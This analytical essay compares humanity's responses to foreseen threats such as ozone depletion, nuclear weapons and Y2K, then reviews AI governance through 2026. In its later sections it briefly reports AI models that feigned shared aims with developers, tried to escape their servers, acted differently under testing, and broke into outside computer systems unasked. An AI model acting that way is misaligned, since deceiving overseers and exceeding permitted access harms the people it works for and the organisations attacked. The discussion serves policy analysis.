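Having few producers probably helped control CFCs, but it was not enough to control atomic weapons, which had even fewer. In 1946 one country had the bomb and one other was trying to build it. Barrett's chapter explains that small numbers normally help because countries can threaten to retaliate. If two countries share a polluted lake, each can often deter the other from polluting by threatening to do the same. With many countries, the threat is less believable, because punishing one cheat means harming everybody. For example, other countries carried out the Kyoto Protocol even after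 the United States refused to join. But retaliation also has to come in time, and a country that had dismantled its atomic bombs could not have replaced them quickly.

Institutions already existed in both the successes and the failures. The World Health Organization was more than 70 years old when COVID-19 appeared, and the United Nations had an atomic energy commission before Baruch presented his plan. Institutions can save time once governments want an agreement, as they did after Chernobyl, but they seem much less able to make governments want one.

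### Substitutes, verification and private gain

Affordable substitutes explain the different outcomes of ozone and climate protection better than treaty design does. Barrett stresses treaty design, since Montreal punished countries that stayed out, while Kyoto left more than 150 countries without limits. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why governments wrote such different treaties. Anomaly points first to the price of substitutes, and adds that expensive energy is hardest on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income on it. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also lists reasonable substitutes among the features that made ozone an easier problem than it looks.

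The Montreal Protocol's design probably mattered more after 1987. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. The fund for poorer countries and the procedure for tightening limits fit that description and help explain how a weak first agreement became a strong one.

In gene splicing, weakened bacteria served as a kind of substitute because they let scientists continue most of their work. But governments sometimes delayed even when acting required little sacrifice. They put off searching for asteroids and storing masks, though neither required anyone to give up a product.

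Verification matters most for weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and concluded that verification was essential. Its clearest example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly broke. However, the gene-splicing moratorium had no inspectors either, and the Montreal Protocol relied on countries to report their own production. Both could tolerate some cheating because one violation would not have given the violator power over everyone else.

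The choice of what a treaty regulates can make compliance easier to check. Countries began negotiating in the 1920s over how much oily water tankers could dump at sea, but nobody could watch every ship. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which a port inspector could see. Barrett's chapter reports perfect compliance with that rule. The American consultants of 1946 similarly proposed making every unauthorised uranium mine a violation.

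Good verification cannot save an agreement that a party no longer wants. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while international inspectors were confirming that Iran had kept to the deal's limits.

The factor that best separates timely responses from late ones is whether the people who had to act stood to gain privately from acting. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to resume their experiments and keep Congress from regulating their laboratories, and agreeing on rules helped them do both. DuPont needed regulation to create a market for its CFC substitutes. The American government expected to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Funding for the asteroid search increased when the search became useful to astronauts' missions and to a laboratory that wanted to build a spacecraft.

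The prospect of a national benefit was often not enough to prompt timely action. The United States would have benefited greatly from better pandemic preparation, but the officials who would have had to fund it could expect little reward. In climate policy, the United States expected to lose from the Kyoto Protocol, while solar panels spread quickly once manufacturers could make money from them. In 1946, neither nuclear rival thought it would gain by disarming first.

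This explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards, because somebody gains from almost any policy. It is most convincing for ozone, where American officials calculated the gain before the Senate voted on the treaty. It is weaker for asteroids, where the evidence linking the budget to other people's projects is partly circumstantial. It also leaves unclear how large a gain is enough, since smallpox eradication nearly ran out of money despite offering one of the best returns of any government investment.

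## How much seven cases can show

Humanity responded adequately to three of the seven threats: ozone depletion, the largest asteroids and, less certainly, gene splicing. Optimists can object that this understates humanity's record because many other predicted disasters never happened, and pessimists that nobody would be left to record the worst kind of failure. Both objections concern which cases people count, and with only seven, a single choice can change the result substantially.

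### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. One of his examples is Karl Marx, who predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution.

Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The second is that forecasters confuse predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what would happen if nobody acted). Phrasing a warning as a prediction may make it more effective, because most people expect somebody to act and so aren't frightened by "disaster if nobody acts". If the prediction prompts enough action, it turns out wrong, which makes it self-defeating.

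Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 80% minus 0.6 times the chance experts announce. If they announce 80%, people work hard to prevent it and the true chance falls to 32%. If they announce 10%, people relax and the true chance is 74%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5). The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving separate forecasts for what will happen with and without a response. Climate projections already do something similar, with one figure for current policies and another for governments' pledges.

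Schubert thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when it comes too fast, when they can't tell whether it is coming, or when it seems less pressing than everyday concerns. Conflict, free-riding and unexpected technical difficulty also make it more likely. The slow responses among the seven cases mostly fit this explanation, since free-riding delayed climate policy and conflict wrecked the Baruch Plan. But Schubert gives examples of the bias without counting how often it occurs. Testing for it properly would take a representative sample of predictions and their outcomes, which would be hard to collect.

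### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

The *Dilbert* cartoonist Scott Adams went much further. According to *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, he believed that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed", and so expected runaway machine intelligence to turn out all right. His other examples included global famine, nuclear war and the exhaustion of the world's oil. Schubert claims only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, which stronger reasons might outweigh. He also warns that optimistic predictions, like pessimistic ones, can be self-defeating.

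Readers of Schubert's post replied with disasters that people had failed to stop:

- Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War.
- Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 while still fighting Britain, though many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again.
- The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but its crew still sent off lifeboats with empty seats.
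- Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders assumed that the authorities had tamed recessions.

These disasters are weak counterexamples to Adams's law because most of them unfolded quickly or surprised the people involved. Climate change, which another reader raised, is a better one. Scientists warned of it in 1965, it moves slowly, and some of the harm has arrived. COVID-19 also followed decades of warnings. Adams could answer that governments may still fix the climate, but if every unfinished disaster counts as avoided, no disaster could disprove the law while it is still unfolding.

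Adams's own examples have problems too. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised nearly everyone, so it is hardly a disaster that people foresaw and avoided. One reader also asked how many of the disasters on his list had ever been real.

### The Year 2000 problem

Schubert counts the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, among the disasters that people averted. Programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

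In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, puts the worldwide cost of repairs at $300–500 billion, though he calls the figure poorly evidenced. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives about $100 billion for the United States, and Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* gives about £20 billion for Britain.

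Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people soon complained about the cost of the preparations. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist Brian Arthur (2000) mocked them with a story about a medieval town that hires rat preventers, sees no rats and regrets the expense. We can't tell from the absence of rats alone whether the town wasted its money, so it helps to know what happened in towns that didn't pay for prevention.

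John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger beforehand, made this comparison in *The Y2K scare* (2005). Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. That September, a US Senate panel was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. No country had a major breakdown. Small businesses and schools that had done little also reported few problems. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", repairing whatever broke, and reserved thorough checks for a few critical systems.

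Defenders of the spending answer that Italy did prepare. Estimates quoted by Martyn Thomas put its spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. (Telephone lines stand in for computers because there were no good counts of computers.) Late starters also got more for their money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under United Nations auspices, reported that automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents later. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait too. It could have, but nobody would have developed the tools if every country had waited. This reply works better for Italy than for the small firms that did almost nothing, although some of them benefited when suppliers corrected their products.

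The most frightening forecasts were about chips embedded in machinery, and they were far too high. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 suggested that 0.001% would.

But fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000 a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

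Both sides are probably partly right. According to Computerworld, the research firm IDC estimated that organisations had overspent by about $70 billion, roughly a fifth of IDC's $320 billion estimate of total spending. Quiggin thinks they wasted most of the money. The evidence for repairing large, critical systems is much stronger than the evidence for checking every fax machine.

Quiggin blames the waste partly on lawsuits. A manager who skipped repairs could expect blame for any breakdown, while nobody got into trouble for spending too much. Officials who prepare for pandemics have the opposite incentive, which may be why they spend too little. Quiggin found no serious study of costs and benefits after 2000, and wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

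### Which warnings people remember

People tend to remember a warning if a triumph or a disaster followed. The Montreal Protocol and COVID-19 are famous, but few people know how governments stopped oil tankers from dumping oily water at sea. A list of famous cases probably has too many extreme outcomes and too few middling ones. It is hard to say whether this makes humanity's record look better or worse overall.

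*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) uses an example to show how much the method of choosing cases matters. A researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he looked only for people who had reached 100. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young and all had reached 100, it would be good evidence. Anyone who lists historical warnings today is in the researcher's original position, because the outcomes are already known.

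False warnings cause a different distortion. When nothing happens, people either forget the warning or count it as a disaster avoided. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct, and people act effectively on half of the 100 without knowing which are correct. Ten disasters happen, and the other 90 warnings are followed by no disaster. Someone who counts all 90 as successes, as Adams does, would conclude that people avoid 90% of disasters, when they avoided only half of the real ones.

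Leaving out false warnings gives the right success rate, but it makes past leaders look more foolish than they were. If only 20 of 100 warnings were true, for example, leaders heard all 100 and couldn't tell which 20 to believe. This effect is smaller when false warnings are rare, and the European Environment Agency found that they were rare among the hazards it studied.

### The anthropic shadow

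If people had ignored a warning and the disaster had killed everyone, no historian would be alive to list it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

Teruji Thomas examines one of their examples. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption in a given period, and humans survive the eruption in 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 worlds with survivors, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their records for that period. Survivors who trusted those records would estimate the chance of an eruption at about 9% instead of 50%.

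Thomas replies that survival is itself evidence. If an eruption had a 50% chance of happening in any period, humans would have a 55% chance of surviving that period and a 0.25% chance of surviving ten in a row (0.55¹⁰). If the chance of an eruption were 1 in 11, they would have a 43% chance of surviving all ten. People who are alive after ten periods have strong reason to think that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that over a long record this evidence cancels out the bias, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. He argues that a Martian who watched the Earth from safety, and would have lived to record its destruction, has the same relevant evidence as a human and should reach the same estimate.

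This argument seems right to many people when applied to volcanoes, though Thomas acknowledges that it depends on disputed principles about probability. It is less helpful for foreseen threats. Survival is evidence that extinction has been unlikely so far, but that could be because few threats could cause it, not because people responded well. Most of the seven threats would probably have left survivors even if everyone had ignored the warnings, so the anthropic shadow is a smaller problem for this list than the choice of famous cases.

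### Estimating a success rate

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a success rate from a few trials. After s successes in n trials, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that before the first trial, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Three adequate responses to seven threats give an estimate of 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. The uncertainty in this estimate can be measured by giving each possible rate p a weight proportional to p³(1 − p)⁴, which is how well it fits three successes and four failures. The middle 95% of the total weight lies between 16% and 76%.

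| How the cases are counted | Successes | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the previous section | 3 of 7 | 44% | 16–76% |
| Asteroids become a failure, because NASA missed its 2020 deadline | 2 of 7 | 33% | 9–65% |
| Gene splicing drops out as a false alarm | 2 of 6 | 38% | 10–71% |
| The two nuclear cases become one failure | 3 of 6 | 50% | 18–82% |
| The Year 2000 problem joins as a success | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21–79% |

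Each of these changes is defensible and moves the estimate by 6 to 11 percentage points. Narrowing the range to about 10 points either side of the estimate would take around 95 cases.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the rule treats the cases as random draws with the same chance of success. But people chose these cases for their fame, and the chance of success seems to depend heavily on whether those who must act gain from acting, so a single rate for all foreseen threats may not be very meaningful.

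Seven cases are still enough to cast doubt on very optimistic claims. If people responded adequately to 90% of foreseen threats, a random sample of seven would include three or fewer successes only about 0.3% of the time. These seven were not chosen at random, so someone defending the 90% rate could argue that the list leaves out many successes. But they would need to find 36 adequate responses for the four failures to make up only 10% of cases, and the list includes only three.

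## The response to warnings about advanced AI so far

Scientists began warning in the 1950s that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and governments began to act on the danger in 2023. Since then, governments have issued declarations, collected promises from companies and passed a few laws, mostly about managing and disclosing risks. None of these laws limits how quickly companies may make AI more capable. The outcome is not yet known, and loss of control has so far done little harm.

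### Warnings from Turing to 2023

In his 1951 lecture, Turing expected machines to take control, but he hardly explained how. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how it could happen in a 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that a machine pursues the purpose people put into it, which may not be the purpose they really want. If the machine also works much faster than they do, they may notice the mistake too late to stop it. Because Wiener provided this explanation, 1960 is a reasonable date for the first credible public warning.

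In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, explained why progress in AI might suddenly speed up. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

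Warnings about advanced AI stayed obscure until Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. That May, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all continued to build more powerful systems.

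### Who disputes the warnings

Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, answered Wiener in *Science* within months. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, makes a related argument today. He thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines.

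Others have argued that the danger is too remote to worry about. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that society will adopt AI over decades, as it did electricity, and that people can decide how much power to give it. Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing.

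Ng's argument has held up worst. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to dismiss, because a very capable system is dangerous mainly if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking power. Most researchers are somewhere in between. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%.

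### Statements, promises and laws

| Date | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US order to report on the largest training runs | Binding until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Binding, with fines |
| September 2025 | California's frontier AI law | Binding, with fines |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
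| December 2026 | Three proposals in the US Congress | None yet |
| 2027 | Britain's Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed |

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate, but accepted no obligations. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and not to release models whose risks they could not control. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 summit in Paris.

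President Joe Biden had issued the first binding measure two days before the Bletchley meeting. His order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, and it listed AI evading human control among the dangers. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The EU AI Act took effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents and to assess and reduce serious risks, which under an official code of practice include loss of control. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the law's rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring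 to December 2027, but that delay has little bearing on loss of control.

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise the alarm. But each company writes its own plan, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation of more than $2 trillion. The law's influence may grow, because *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) finds that California's decisions on how to apply it will affect AI rules elsewhere.

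How long governments took to respond depends almost entirely on which warning is used as the starting point. The delay was 63 years from Wiener's warning in 1960, nine years from Bostrom's 2014 book and five months from the 2023 extinction statement. Counting from 1960 overstates the delay, because governments had nothing to regulate then. By 2023, AI companies had been working towards human-level AI for years, so counting from the extinction statement understates it.

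None of these measures is adequate. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the institute is right, even a law requiring every company to use the best available methods might not remove most of the risk.

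### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, much as Good had predicted. It asked leading laboratories to consider agreeing to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

During security tests in 2026, AI models from several companies broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had about 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives. They wrote that companies were close to automating AI research and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government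 to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down, namely that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had three proposals:

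1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two would be far more useful now, since today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His point about research is fair, but the 2023 letter also asked for time to set up regulators and audits, and governments could have used that time regardless of what the models could do.

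In November Amodei turned the proposals into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, although Anthropic had raised the possibility of one in June.

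According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. From the opposite side, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

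The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on the speed of AI development tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself presented coordination as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, Karpf notes that two of his rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. They would have little reason to support a rule that only preserved Anthropic's lead, though all three might gain from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason for someone else to write the law, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

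### The White House and Congress

Trump's statements have changed from month to month. On 14 September he called the risk that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

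Trump described the one-page accord as "morally binding". According to Basu, the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the six companies agreed on deadlines with the task force. Each is to have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and no date is set for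 the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the European or Californian laws. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three most serious proposals are newer or recently revised. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

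- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
- **The MONITOR Act** also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which in effect means it could ban fully automated AI research.

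The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but the act's main weakness is that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Talks between governments

Amodei's third step, an agreement with China, has barely begun. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. At Shenzhen in November, where the leaders also promised talks on nuclear risks, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's government said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no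 such agreement in the written statements. Biden and Xi had issued a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. The government has also budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, one of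 the few public figures for the cost of the response.

Parliament has pressed for stronger rules at home, but the government wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British law would then depend on other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, so another statement of principles seems achievable. However, G20 agreements are not usually binding, and Trump had announced his opposition to robust regulation 11 days before Burnham spoke.

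### What the public thinks

Most Americans would support more caution. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Voters also want the next president to back a slowdown, according to a poll that Hashim and colleagues describe.

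Many people who are concerned about AI worry more about jobs or misinformation than about losing control of it. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans directly in 2025, about four in ten said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Surveys seldom make people choose between AI and other problems. The low priority Americans gave to preventing extinction in Coleman and colleagues' survey may help explain why politicians could leave the subject alone for so long.

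### Did the 2026 incidents work as warning shots?

The break-ins alarmed people in the industry. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training its models and that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei cited the OpenAI case as one of his two reasons for a slowdown. Basu describes the White House accord, signed ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, as Washington's response to the summer's safety failures.

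But some of what followed would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had already asked in June for a coordinated slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* based its request on the automation of research and did not mention the break-ins. Members of the House proposed the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they must have been drafting it before then.

The shift in the proposals before Congress since then is a better sign of influence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. By December all three proposals left stronger state laws in place, and two of them went much further than the July bill. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles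 much technology law, said he supported a "kill switch" for rogue models, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). The November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January, also changed what seemed possible, so the incidents were not the only cause of the shift.

So far the incidents have led to promises, deadlines and draft laws, but no new binding rule in the United States. Like the treaties that followed Chernobyl, the channel for reporting incidents to China costs little and fills an obvious gap. Limits on the speed of AI development would cost companies far more. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until July 2028, two years after OpenAI's disclosure.

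## Whether the record carries over to AI

The claim that humans would see a threat coming and respond has four steps: noticing the danger, accepting it, acting in time and acting effectively. The seven cases support the first step much better than the other three. People noticed the danger from AI long ago. The later steps look harder than they were for ozone, mainly because AI changes in months and the people building it gain so much from continuing. A few things seem to make those steps easier, such as the small number of leading developers.

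### Noticing and accepting the danger

The record includes only threats that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often people notice a coming catastrophe. This matters little for AI, since Norbert Wiener explained in 1960 how people might lose control of machines. Recognising which AI system is dangerous could be harder, because a system might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas CFCs behaved the same way whether or not chemists were measuring them.

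None of the seven threats could itself plan, deceive or persuade, as an AI might. The closest precedent is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, in which people hid the threat from other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they list AI models that pretended to share their developers' aims and models that tried to escape from their servers. Researchers caught these models, often in contrived tests, and a more capable model might hide such behaviour better.

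Getting people to accept the danger is also harder than it was for ozone. Scientists could fly through the ozone hole and measure the chlorine, but nobody can measure a loss of control that has not happened. Expert estimates therefore depend heavily on assumptions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median expert said 5% if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, and 1% if it progresses slowly.

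People may accept that AI is dangerous and still not stop. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. The United States is still pushing for leadership in AI, even though 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing that push.

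### If the danger is overstated

Some critics think governments have little to respond to. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that AI will improve itself as a trope from the 1960s. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", as the comparison with apes does. The psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

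If these critics are right, a weak response would not be a failure. Governments that responded weakly would be like the small firms that ignored the Year 2000 problem and came to no harm.

The best reply is that people who expected slow progress have recently been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also makes self-improvement harder to dismiss as a trope.

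This reply works better against Newport than against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is partly about how quickly people will adopt AI and how much power they will give it, which no benchmark measures. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates AI's direction from the speed and scale of the change. The speed matters most for governments, and someone who agrees that AI will increasingly build better AI can still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years.

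### A three-year response against the forecasts

METR, a research group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. At that pace, as much progress would happen during a three-year delay as used to happen in six years.

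The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

METR's report sharply changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a group of forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports far more cautious forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it does.

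The shortest response lag in the record is three years, for the gene-splicing rules. If governments began work on a binding limit on AI development in December 2026 and matched that speed, the limit would arrive in December 2029. The table compares the forecasts with the lags in the earlier cases, which were 3, 13, 13, 18, 25 and 32 years.

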